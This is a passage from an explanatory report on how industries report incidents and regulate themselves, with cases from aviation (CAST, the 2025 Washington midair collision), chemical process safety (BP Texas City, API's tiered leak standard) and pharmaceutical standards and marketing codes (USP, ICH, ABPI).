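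The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs an ASAP programme for smaller operators, ran into this problem in 2025. Its members filed 210 reports in January and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offers several explanations, including better weather and safer flying, but acknowledges that people may have reported less of what happened. ACSF (2026) later concluded that its data could show where risk was concentrated but not how much the risk had changed. An insurer that charged more to airlines with many reports would penalise the honest ones and soon receive fewer reports.

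### Did the safety team cut deaths by 83%?

CAST's main claim is about deaths, so it doesn't depend on people's willingness to report mistakes. In 1997 two national commissions called for the accident rate to fall by 80% within ten years. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* states that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. *CAST Safety Enhancements*, a reference page, credits the team's measures with the whole improvement. The FAA more cautiously credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

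According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the FAA's original goal in 1998 was to reduce the number of fatal accidents per million flight hours. Fatality risk also accounts for the share of people aboard who died. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) counts it in full planeloads, so an accident that kills everyone aboard counts as 1 and an accident that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. The 65 accidents in its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) add up to 13.9 planeloads, or about 0.6 a year. With so few deaths, a single crash or the choice of first and last year can change the result a great deal.

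Flying was also getting safer long before CAST existed. Worldwide, a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997, according to figures that Flight Safety Foundation took from an academic study. It fell again to one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007. In *Steady Improvement*, Werfelman (2024) describes this as a drop of about 50% every ten years.

This gives a rough way to divide the credit. If the American risk would have halved in ten years anyway, the general trend accounts for 50 of the 83 percentage points, leaving 33 for CAST and anything else special to the United States in those years. That would still be a big achievement, since it removes about two-thirds of the risk the trend would have left. But the worldwide figures are averages over whole decades and cover very different airlines, so this is only an illustration.

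New equipment is a particularly strong rival explanation. *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025), from the airline pilots' union ALPA, describes how regulators responded to the crash by requiring airliners to carry devices that warn the crew when the ground is close. Later versions warned earlier. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that, as of February 2009, no aircraft with a working terrain awareness system had ever flown into the ground under control, which is how Flight 514 crashed. CAST promoted these systems too, so no one can neatly separate its contribution from the equipment's.

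Pilots' performance had also been changing. *Pilot error in air carrier mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) examined 558 US airline mishaps and found that the share involving pilot error fell from 42% in 1983–1987 to 25% in 1998–2002. CAST's first measures could not have affected much of that period.

Unlike Responsible Care, CAST worked across its whole industry, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. They could instead check whether airlines that adopted a particular measure early improved before the rest. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that CAST helped, but we can't tell how much it contributed to the 83% change in American aviation.

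### Warnings that went unheeded near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter flying along the Potomac collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on an established route that crossed the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the route's maximum height over the eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

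Pilots had been reporting the danger of a collision for years. Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), testimony to Congress by the NTSB's chair, cites 85 ASAP reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, or about one and a half a month. Radar data showed helicopters on two of the local routes coming within 500 feet of an airliner 5.6 times a month. The two figures use different definitions and cover different periods, but they suggest that voluntary reports captured only some of the close calls.

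Few people could see the whole pattern. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, belonged to ASIAS but had no access to the radar data. The Army did not take part in ASIAS. ASIAS had some measurements of how close aircraft came to each other, but its staff did not actively monitor them. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that their flights were setting off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

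The FAA had the most information. One of its automated systems flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near midair collision. After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route. They later asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because "hotspots" was a term for hazards on the ground. "The data was there. The data was in their own systems," Homendy told reporters, as quoted in Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026).

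The controllers had flagged the location years before the crash, so hindsight is a weak defence, even though warnings can always be found afterwards, especially in a collection of more than two million reports. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations in the formal finding of probable cause.

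The case of New York's LaGuardia Airport is less clear. In March 2026 an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck on a runway there, killing both pilots. The previous summer, an airline captain had written to ASRS that LaGuardia was starting to feel like Washington before the accident there, and added, "Please do something." CBS News' *Pilots at LaGuardia have complained about close calls* (2026) reports that this captain was complaining about another aircraft crossing the runway, which is a different hazard. But CBS also found at least 122 ASRS reports of ground conflicts at LaGuardia since 2000, at least 17 involving ground vehicles.

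### How much to keep secret

Journalists could look up the LaGuardia warnings because ASRS publishes its records with names removed. The company-level programmes are much more closed. In August 2025 the FAA proposed to shield the U.S. Aviation Safety Team's material from disclosure. The team is a new body that grew out of the board of ASIAS and now sits above CAST. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) would keep the safety problems that companies submit confidential until the team had validated them and approved their release. The protection would have no end date, but it would not cover crime, drug or alcohol abuse, falsification, or reckless or intentional misconduct.

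The FAA argues that companies take part voluntarily and would be reluctant to share sensitive information that might become public, perhaps before anyone had checked it. NATA (2025), a trade association for aviation businesses, supports strong protection for the same reason. This argument worked for ASRS, and it is convincing for confessions and unconfirmed suspicions.

But the proposal would also cover records of which companies had adopted the recommended safety measures and how well those measures had worked. Outsiders need this information to judge whether CAST is effective. Disclosing that an airline had failed to adopt a measure it agreed to might embarrass the airline and perhaps lead to a lawsuit, but that is less serious than a pilot losing their career for admitting a mistake. The FAA says it may publish anonymized summaries, which would help if they gave the share of airlines that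 had adopted each measure.

The NTSB's recommendations after the Washington collision suggest a better way to decide which safety data to keep confidential. The NTSB asked the FAA to define objectively when two aircraft are too close, and to publish a database of such encounters and their locations. Radar data doesn't depend on anyone admitting a mistake, so publishing it shouldn't discourage pilots from reporting. The NTSB also asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit how the FAA shares and uses its safety data, and to publish the results.

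### Conditions for trusting a reporting system

An outsider judging a reporting system should first check whether the people who receive reports can punish those who send them. NASA, which receives the aviation reports, can't, and by 1996 it had handled more than 338,000 without breaching any reporter's confidentiality. It also consults a committee of aviation groups before changing its policies, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. The programme's funding is a weaker point, because the FAA agreed to pay for it even though the reports can embarrass the FAA. Wiles reports in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that a review in 2025 made some pilots worry about cuts, although officials called the review routine.

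Immunity should be just wide enough to make an honest mistake safe to admit. The exclusions for accidents, crimes and deliberate acts let a regulator defend the scheme in public, and the ten-day deadline stops people from waiting to see whether they have been caught. A company that vaguely promises its staff "no blame" gives them less protection, because they can't tell in advance what the promise covers.

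People must also see that someone uses their reports. Reynard warned that most would stop reporting if they saw no results, so ASRS sent each person who reported the returned strip, a letter of thanks and a copy of its newsletter. In its first quarter it issued 130 alerts and received responses to 108. The Washington controllers, by contrast, recalled hearing little from senior managers about why the FAA had not adopted their proposals. An outsider can ask the people who run any scheme how many of its warnings led to a change, how many recipients rejected with reasons, and how many nobody answered.

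None of this replaces an independent accident investigator. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country (NTSB, *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, 2025), so an airline can't decline to take part. The NTSB is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise it. Its investigators revealed United's near miss after the TWA crash and, fifty years later, showed how much the FAA had known about the helicopter route. But the NTSB can only recommend changes, and it listed the FAA's failure to carry out earlier NTSB recommendations as one of the factors in the Washington collision.

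## Defining incidents and opening the records: chemical process accidents

An airliner crash is clearly an accident, but chemical plants and oil refineries have many small leaks, most of which harm nobody. Somebody has to decide which leaks are serious enough to record and who may read the records. If the companies decide both, outsiders should look closely at how they define a recordable leak.

A process accident is a fire, explosion or toxic release that begins when material escapes from plant equipment, such as a tank, pipe or reactor. A worker who falls off a ladder has had a workplace accident but not a process accident, unless a leak caused the fall.

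### How good injury figures misled BP and its regulator

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tall distillation tower while restarting a unit. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, found that at 1:04 pm the liquid was 158 feet deep while the control system showed 7.9 feet. Flammable liquid forced open the relief valves and poured into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum overflowed, and the liquid ignited and exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured.

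On the CSB's recommendation, BP formed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The journalist Izundu reported that the panel concluded BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were controlling process hazards. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that OSHA had made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005.

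A hypothetical refinery shows how this can happen. After a campaign to prevent falls, its injuries drop from 20 one year to 10 the next. Meanwhile, it saves money by postponing pipe inspections, which raises the yearly chance of a fatal explosion tenfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 100. There is still a 99% chance that the year will end without an explosion, in which case the only change in the safety figures will be that injuries have halved.

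Some people at Texas City were worried anyway. The CSB's report lists "Texas City kills someone" as a key risk for 2005. According to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, executives had issued a "challenge" to cut the budget by 25% that year.

### A database for members only

Companies can learn privately from one another's accidents. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up in 1985, has more than 225 corporate members and runs the Process Safety Incident Database for them. Vaughan and Kelly, in *CCPS Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)*, explain that CCPS adapted the database from Exxon's internal system to collect incidents with "high learning value".

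Suppose a pump seal fails at a member's plant. An employee writes a report covering the equipment, what the plant was doing at the time, what set off the incident and whether it hurt anyone. The company's database administrator must approve the report before it enters the database. The system then removes the names of the company and the person who submitted it. Engineers at other participating companies can search the entry but may use it only internally. Governments and regulators can't join, according to CCPS's *Participation in PSID*, and members may not discuss the contents with outsiders unless CCPS agrees in writing.

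A chemical company decides which incidents to report outside the plant, so an incident that embarrasses its managers may never reach the engineers who could learn from it. A pilot, by contrast, can report to ASRS without asking the airline.

Members use the database to analyse hazards, investigate accidents and train staff, according to CCPS's *Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)*. The database is small. Powder & Bulk Solids' *7 Chemical Process Safety Resources You Need to Bookmark Now* puts it at more than 830 incidents over more than two decades, or roughly 40 a year, while US refineries alone reported 259 of their more serious leaks and fires for 2025. CCPS expects each participant to submit at least one incident a year, but outsiders can't see whether companies withhold their worst cases or how often members have changed a plant because of something they read there.

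### Sorting leaks into tiers

The Texas City explosion also led to a more public kind of record. In 2007 the CSB asked API and the United Steelworkers, the main refinery workers' union, to lead the development of a standard for measuring process safety. API published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010. It has four tiers:

- Tier 1 is for leaks with the most serious consequences.
- Tier 2 is for leaks with lesser consequences.
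- Tier 3 is mainly for near misses, such as a pressure that exceeds its safe limit before a safety device stops it.
- Tier 4 is for the state of the company's safety management, such as whether it completes inspections and training on time.

Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators, which record failures that have already had consequences. Tiers 3 and 4 are mostly leading indicators, which can give warning. The standard defines Tiers 1 and 2 precisely, and companies must report them publicly each year. Each site chooses its own measures for Tiers 3 and 4.

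API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) sets the limits for outdoor leaks of flammable gas at 500 kg in any one hour for Tier 1 and 50 kg for Tier 2. Indoors, where gas is more dangerous, the limits are 50 kg and 25 kg. The guide sets separate limits for injuries, evacuations and fire damage. The table applies these rules to a leaking gas pipe.

| What happens | Tier | Why |
|---|---|---|
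| 800 kg escapes outdoors within an hour and drifts away | 1 | It is over 500 kg |
| 800 kg escapes outdoors at a steady rate over two hours | 2 | Only 400 kg escapes in any one hour |
| 60 kg escapes inside a building within an hour | 1 | It is over the indoor limit of 50 kg |
| 40 kg escapes outdoors and burns a worker, who misses the next day | 1 | An injury that costs a day's work is enough |
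| 800 kg escapes outdoors, catches fire and does $3,500 of damage | 2 | The damage is between $2,500 and $100,000 |
| 800 kg escapes outdoors, catches fire and does $2,000 of damage | Neither | The damage is under $2,500 |

The last two results look odd because the leak drops to a lower tier by catching fire. Once a leak ignites, companies classify it by the damage and any injuries or evacuations, regardless of how much leaked. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), which gives the $3,500 fire as an example, says this is because the damage represents the leak's "full potential for harm". That is doubtful, since gas that ignites as it escapes may burn as a jet and do little damage, while the same amount could explode if it accumulated before igniting.

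The definitions also change. The second edition raised the Tier 1 limit for fire damage from $25,000 to $100,000, according to Chemical Processing. The third, in 2021, moved outdoor spills of strong acids from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and dropped moderate acids altogether, because corrosive spills had tended to do less harm than toxic or flammable ones. CCPS acknowledges that this change may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount spilled. API (2026) published a fourth edition in August, which adjusts the dollar limits for inflation and revises how companies assess fires and leaks, so some results in the table may change.

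### What the published rates can show

To compare sites of different sizes, companies convert their counts into a rate:

Tier 1 rate = (Tier 1 events ÷ total hours worked) × 200,000

For 2025, API reports 77 Tier 1 events at 92 US refineries, a rate of 0.0574 per 200,000 hours worked. One hundred people work about that many hours in a year. The rate implies a total of about 268 million hours, including those worked by contractors.

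The average refinery had 0.84 Tier 1 events in the year. If such events occur at random, a refinery with average risk has about a 43% chance of having none in a year. A refinery with twice that risk still has a 19% chance, so one clean year is weak evidence that a site is safe.

Even for the whole industry, the trend depends on the starting point. The 2025 rate was 40% lower than in 2015 but 5% higher than in 2016. AFPM, the refiners' trade association, states in *Health & Safety* that Tier 1 rates have halved over the last decade. API, more cautiously, warns that year-to-year changes are not usually reliable and instead uses a five-year average, which has fallen by 33% since 2012 but has levelled off recently. Some of the fall could come from the changes in definition, which API's table does not mark.

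A count also gives very different events the same weight. A fire that does $100,000 of damage adds one to the Tier 1 total, as would another disaster like the one at Texas City. Since 2021 companies have had to give each Tier 1 event a severity score of 1 to 135 points, but API's yearly summary contains only counts and rates.

### The dispute over who wrote it

The CSB had wanted the drafting committee to include unions, government, environmental groups and scientists as well as industry. The United Steelworkers joined and took part in 10 of the committee's 11 meetings and conference calls, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023). The union walked out on 4 August 2009. IndustriALL's *Steelworkers Say US Oil Industry Tainting Safety-Practice Standards* (2009) reports that the union objected to the number of industry representatives and felt that the other side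 was not serious about transparency, overtime or contract labour.

API replied that the union cared more about its bargaining position than about protecting workers (Occupational Health & Safety, *Steelworkers, API Part Ways on Refinery Fatigue Standard*, 2009). Unions do bargain over overtime, and the same talks covered a second standard, on fatigue. But the CSB agreed with the union about the committee. In its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, which sets out its assessment from 2012 and 2013, the CSB judged that the membership had been "far too heavily weighted towards industry" even before the union left.

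The CSB found that the standard had made progress by giving the industry common definitions and including contractors, who can make up half the workforce. But it also listed nine shortcomings. Tier 1 and 2 events were too rare to judge most sites by, and the committee had no statisticians, who might have dealt with this problem. Tier 3 and 4 data could not be compared between sites, and companies had no firm duty to publish them. The standard also did too little to protect employees who reported near misses.

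Keim (2012), in *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*, replied for the industry that refineries and chemical plants use such different processes that each site needs its own warning signs, and that a single definition would make those signs less useful. Keim added that the committee had included academics, government and labour, and that API had tried hard to recruit more widely. Keim also expected API to publish results that identified individual companies, starting with the 2014 data.

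The point about warning signs is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a site couldn't publish its own measures for neighbours to follow over time. API's summary for 2011 to 2025 gives only industry totals, but the American Chemistry Council publishes figures for each Responsible Care member, using API's method.

In October 2022 the CSB closed the case as an "acceptable alternative action". Its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) credits API with several improvements but states that the expectation of a diverse committee "has not been met". None of those improvements would require companies to publish Tiers 3 and 4, which API still describes as intended for internal use.

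### Records that outsiders can read

The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 requires national governments to report major chemical accidents to eMARS, a database that the European Commission runs and anyone can search online. Unlike in the CCPS database, a company can't veto an entry. The public version leaves out the names of the company and the site, so readers can learn how an accident happened but can't use the database to check a particular company's accident record.

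The CSB's public list of accidental releases names the company and gives the place and date. Congress provided for a reporting rule in 1990, but the CSB issued one only in 2020, after campaigners sued and a court ordered it to act. Companies must now report an accidental release to the CSB within eight hours if it causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. In 2025 the list began to include short accounts of what went wrong.

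These two records and API's standard draw the line in different places. The table gives the main limits.

| | API Tier 1 (2021 edition) | CSB reporting rule | eMARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to workers | One injury that costs a day's work | One death or hospital admission | One death, or six people in hospital for at least a day |
| Property damage on site | $100,000 | $1 million | €2 million |
| Flammable gas released, with no other harm | 500 kg in an hour outdoors | Not reportable | Usually 2.5 tonnes |

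A fire that consumes a few hundred kilograms of gas, does $300,000 of damage and hurts nobody therefore counts as a Tier 1 event under API's definition but is too small for either public record. An industry scheme can define incidents more strictly than the public records do and still give outsiders less information about individual companies.

### An investigator whose funding keeps coming into question

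The White House's budget for the 2026 fiscal year proposed closing the CSB as part of a plan to "redefine the proper role of the Federal Government", according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). Some of the industries the CSB investigates objected. A spokeswoman for the Chlorine Institute, which represents chlorine producers, told The Spokesman-Review that the group was "deeply concerned".

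Congress rejected the proposal and in January 2026 approved $14 million, enough to run the CSB until 30 September, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). The president's next budget again gave the CSB nothing. OPB (2026) counted this as President Trump's sixth attempt to defund the agency, and the proposal came up for debate while the CSB was investigating a chemical disaster in Longview, Washington. The president also appoints the board's members, and an administration can stall the board's work even if Congress keeps funding it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

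### Candour inside, credibility outside

Confidentiality can make companies more candid about near misses, as it does with pilots. It is much harder to justify for deaths, large fires and evacuations, which the neighbours probably know about already. eMARS shows that a database can withhold names and still be open to the public.

An engineer can reasonably trust a closed database for ideas about what might go wrong, because the people who write the entries know the equipment and have little to gain from inventing a failure. The database can't show how often things go wrong, since companies choose what to submit. API's rates are better for that, at least when they cover the whole industry over several years and the definitions stay the same. The CSB's list can show that a particular company had a serious accident, but a company's absence from the list is weak evidence of safety. *The Report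 of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) warned that a long period without a process accident can breed complacency.

An insurer deciding whether to cover one refinery needs to know about overdue inspections, failed equipment tests and alarms that nobody acted on. The public records leave out this Tier 3 and 4 information, but API's standard requires each site to report it to its employees every year. The insurer can therefore ask for the same report, in confidence if necessary, and treat a refusal as a reason for caution.

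## Deciding who writes and adopts the standard: drug quality, testing and marketing rules

The CSB objected that industry held too many seats on the committee that wrote API's leak standard. An outsider also needs to know who votes on the final text, who makes it binding and who acts when a company breaks it. Three sets of pharmaceutical rules divide these jobs differently. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP) sets quality standards for medicines. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) issues guidelines on how to test new drugs. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), a trade association, has a code for marketing prescription drugs.

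| | USP | ICH | ABPI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Expert volunteers and USP's staff | Scientists from companies and regulators | The trade association |
| Who has the final vote | Experts without a conflict of interest | Regulators | Member companies |
| Who makes it binding | Congress, in advance, for every new edition | Each country's regulator | Companies, by joining or agreeing to follow it |
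| Who enforces it | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Each country's regulator | A body that the trade association set up |

### A private rulebook with legal force

American doctors created the pharmacopeia in 1820 so that a medicine would be the same in New York as in Philadelphia. Its publisher, a private non-profit organisation, is also called USP. Each entry, called a monograph, sets a drug's strength, quality and purity and gives the laboratory tests for checking them. Congress gave these standards legal force in 1906, and USP credits James Beal, its chairman at the time, with writing much of the final bill. A 1926 survey of 23 national pharmacopeias found that only those of the United States and Venezuela came from private organisations.

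USP's *Rules and Procedures of the 2025-2030 Council of Experts* (2026) explain how a standard changes. Anyone can request a revision. USP normally publishes the proposal and allows at least 90 days for comments before a committee of experts votes. The new text usually takes effect six months after publication, although USP can move faster if patients are in danger. Committee members must act as individuals and not for their employers. They can't vote where they have a conflict of interest, but they can join the discussion if they disclose it. According to USP, more than 100 FDA staff take part as government liaisons, who can speak but not vote.

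Outsiders can ask for the minutes of open meetings, which should record when a member abstained because of a conflict of interest. But USP keeps members' statements of their interests confidential, even from the government liaisons, so outsiders can't tell whether a member who voted should have abstained.

The FDA enforces USP's standards once they take effect, but it doesn't approve them and can't veto them. A drug that falls short is legally "adulterated", and the agency can have it seized. The law, as published on govinfo, does give the FDA some power over the tests. If a monograph allows 1% of an impurity but prescribes a test that can't detect it, the FDA can tell USP that the test is inadequate. If USP doesn't fix the test within a reasonable time, the FDA must prescribe a better one by regulation. It can't use this power to lower the 1% limit. Manufacturers can sell a drug that differs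 from the standard if the label plainly states the difference.

Courts have long been uneasy about letting a private body write law. In 1896 Ohio prosecuted someone for selling cochineal, a colouring for medicines, that met the 1880 edition of the pharmacopeia but not the 1893 edition. The state's supreme court sided with the seller, holding that legislators could adopt an existing book but could not let its editors create new crimes later. Federal law does cover later editions, and that remains open to challenge. In 2016, in the case of a Massachusetts pharmacy whose contaminated steroid injections had led to more than 60 deaths, a federal judge agreed that prosecutors could not tell the jury that USP's standards had the force of law. The fraud charges went ahead because prosecutors alleged that the pharmacy had misrepresented its compliance with those standards.

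### How contaminated heparin passed the tests

Heparin, a common blood thinner, has had a USP monograph since 1950. In early 2008, hospitals began to see severe reactions in patients given the drug. USP's *Heparin Contamination* cites hundreds of reported reactions and nearly 150 reported deaths, although a report doesn't prove that the drug caused a death. Baxter, the manufacturer, recalled nine lots.

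The heparin contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper substance that someone had apparently added to save money. USP's potency test measured how a sample affected clotting but did not identify what the sample contained. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (2016) explains that the contaminated drug could pass because the cheaper substance also affected clotting.

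The FDA and several universities and research institutes identified the contaminant. In March the FDA asked USP for help, according to Pharmaceutical Online (2008), and by June USP had added two new tests to the monograph. One determines the structure of molecules from their behaviour in a magnetic field, and the other separates them by how they move in an electric field. PharmTech, a trade magazine, reports that the FDA originally developed both tests. USP completed a second round of changes in October 2009, according to Medical Xpress (2012), and later prepared a third round in response to FDA requests.

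Three months is fast for a legally binding standard, and USP acted before the FDA had to impose tests of its own. But the weak test had stayed in force until patients were harmed, even though USP had updated the monograph several times since 1950. The FDA shares responsibility, because it had been able to demand better tests since 1938. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against letting a private body write the standard, and stronger evidence for having a regulator with its own laboratories, which could find the fault and design a remedy without relying on the manufacturers.

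### Drafting testing rules together

A company that wanted to sell a new drug in Europe, Japan and the United States once had to satisfy three different sets of testing rules, and sometimes to repeat its studies. Regulators and industry associations from the three regions founded ICH in 1990 to reduce this duplication. By its thirtieth anniversary it had published nearly 70 guidelines, according to ICH (2021). After the members choose a topic, a guideline goes through five steps:

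1. Scientists from companies and regulators draft a technical document together.
2. The members endorse the document, and the regulators turn it into a draft guideline.
3. Regulators publish the draft for comment and revise it.
4. The regulators adopt the final version.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own country's procedures.

Companies used to have a stronger position in ICH. The international federation of drug manufacturers hosted its secretariat in Geneva and signed contracts on its behalf. In October 2015 ICH became an independent association under Swiss law, governed by an assembly and with room for regulators from more countries. PharmTech (2015) reported that the reforms also gave regulators the right to approve guidelines without the agreement of industry representatives. Slides from the Pan American Health Organization list a funding model less dependent on industry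 among the aims.

Critics of ICH argue that industry still shapes the agenda. Companies take part from the start, while patients' groups and independent researchers usually first see a text when it goes out for comment, after the drafters have made the main choices. In June 2018, for example, the assembly agreed to start work on three new topics, according to Swissmedic's *ICH Assembly in Kobe, Japan, 2 to 7 June 2018* (2018). One was continuous manufacturing, in which a factory makes a drug in an unbroken flow instead of in batches. Manufacturers have an obvious commercial interest in that topic, though patients may also benefit from more reliable production.

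ICH's defenders can reply that companies know the most about developing drugs, that common rules spare people and animals from unnecessary tests, and that regulators have the final vote. The vote answers the worry that companies will write weak guidelines well, but it answers the worry about the agenda less fully, because regulators can't vote for a guideline nobody has drafted. But regulators can propose topics themselves, and the process doesn't stop a country from making its own rules where ICH has none.

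Regulators have less freedom to change a guideline once they have adopted it. In 2024, ICH commissioned a study of how faithfully regulators were following its guidelines. The European Medicines Agency reports in *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* that the European authorities followed them without "unjustified modifications". If ICH faults regulators for local changes they cannot justify, regulators have to win their arguments before the final vote.

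### Policing advertisements from inside the industry

The ABPI wrote its marketing code in 1958. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which the ABPI set up to work at arm's length, has enforced it since 1993. A doctor can complain to the PMCPA about a misleading advertisement, and a PMCPA panel decides whether the company broke the code. A company must normally try to settle a complaint with its rival before going to the PMCPA. The losing side can appeal to a board. About half the board's members represent industry, and the rest include doctors, a pharmacist, a nurse and a patients' advocate. The ABPI appoints both the panel and the board.

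Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, can still enforce the law on drug advertising, but it routinely declines to investigate a possible breach while the PMCPA, the industry's own enforcement body, is doing so. In effect, the regulator delegates the investigation to the industry body, though not to the company under suspicion.

Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, examined how well this worked in Britain and Sweden, which has a similar system. They read the rules of both schemes and collected every complaint and ruling from 2004 to 2012. They also compared the charges companies paid with estimated drug sales.

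| | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in which a company broke the code | 597 | 536 |
| Particularly serious cases | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from the scheme's own monitoring | 2 | 430 |
| Complaints from the national regulator | 7 | 99 |
| Yearly charges as a share of sales, 2009–2012 | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

Each country averaged more than one breach a week, and misleading claims were the most common kind. One British advertisement for the diabetes drug Actos claimed that the drug raised no long-term cardiovascular concerns, but did not mention that it could cause or worsen heart failure.

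The two schemes found similar numbers of breaches in very different ways. Swedish companies must send much of their advertising to a physician appointed by the trade association, whose monitoring produced almost half of all complaints there. The PMCPA was also supposed to monitor advertising, but in nine years it opened only two cases that way and settled another 25 possible breaches informally. It relied on complaints from others, including at least 45 from companies' current or former employees. Sweden received none from employees. The researchers suggest that confidentiality may help to explain the difference, since Britain generally protects complainants' names and Sweden doesn't. If so, confidentiality encourages reporting here, as it does in aviation.

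British companies paid only about €51 in charges for every €1 million of sales. Zetterqvist and colleagues cite an estimate that American companies spent 9% of sales revenue on promotion. If British companies spent the same share, they were charged €51 for every €90,000 of promotion. The charges were only meant to help cover the cost of running the scheme, and the PMCPA regards publicity as its main sanction. But publicity did not stop some companies from reoffending. Across the two countries, seven companies each had more than ten serious breaches. In Sweden, Bayer kept advertising its impotence drug Levitra as fast-acting despite three successive rulings against the claim.

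These figures can't show whether companies' behaviour improved or got worse. Breaches fell in both countries over the period, but in Sweden they fell by 23% while the amount of advertising that companies submitted fell by 41%. People may also have become less willing to complain. The study also can't show that a government regulator would do better, because it didn't include a country with direct regulation. The US Department of Justice recovered almost $10.5 billion from drug companies in whistleblower cases between January 2009 and September 2012. That was about 0.8% of sales, more than 150 times the British share, and some critics still thought it was too little to deter companies.

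The study does show that companies often broke rules their own association had written. It probably understates how often, because many breaches never reach the authorities, especially those in private conversations between sales representatives and doctors.

### The suspension of Novo Nordisk

The ABPI can also suspend members. In March 2023 it suspended Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Saxenda, for two years. The company had sponsored courses that trained health professionals to set up weight-loss services. According to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group*, the appeal board considered the courses a large, disguised campaign for Saxenda that the company had knowingly funded.

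Novo Nordisk was an influential member of the ABPI. Research Professional News' *Novo Nordisk blocked from pharmaceutical industry group membership for two years* reports that the association's former president was a senior manager at the company. The suspension removed Novo Nordisk from the ABPI's board and working groups and cut off its access to briefings. The company could still sell its drugs, since a trade association has no power over drug sales.

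During the suspension, Novo Nordisk admitted that it had failed to disclose almost £8 million in payments to the healthcare sector, which it blamed on human error. The appeal board reprimanded the company but didn't order another audit because one was already under way, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk reprimanded for failing to disclose payments of almost £8m*. In April 2024 the ABPI's board acknowledged some progress but had serious concerns about the company's culture and whether its global leadership was taking the case seriously enough (PMCPA, 2025). After another audit, the board restored the company's membership in March 2025. The company's British general manager said that it now had the governance to be "fully and effectively self-regulating" (ABPI, 2025).

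This is tougher enforcement than that of Responsible Care, which expelled nobody in its first decade. The ABPI suspended a prominent member, kept checking on it and judged its first improvements insufficient. But European Pharmaceutical Review reports that this was only the eighth sanction of its kind in four decades. And because audit details are confidential, outsiders can't check the board's judgment that the company has changed.

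### Why regulators lean more easily on the first two

Regulators rely on all three arrangements, but the marketing code is the most disputed, partly because drug quality is easier to check. A government chemist can buy a bottle of heparin, run the tests in the monograph and get an answer without the manufacturer's help. But whether an advertisement misleads doctors is often a matter of judgement, and a sales representative's remarks may leave no record.

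Companies' incentives also differ across these kinds of rules. An honest manufacturer benefits when a purity standard keeps out competitors' cheap, adulterated drugs, and most companies save money if they can test a drug once for several countries. A company that exaggerates in an advertisement gains sales, while much of the harm falls on patients and rivals. This gives rivals a reason to complain, and companies made about a quarter of the complaints in both Britain and Sweden. But a company that uses similar tactics may prefer to stay quiet.

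The marketing code is better than the other two in one respect, because the PMCPA publishes a report on each case that names the company. Zetterqvist and colleagues used these reports to count the breaches. An outsider can learn more about an individual company from them than from API's industry-wide leak rates. As with pilots' reports, a long list of cases may partly reflect openness.

### Whether an outsider can say no

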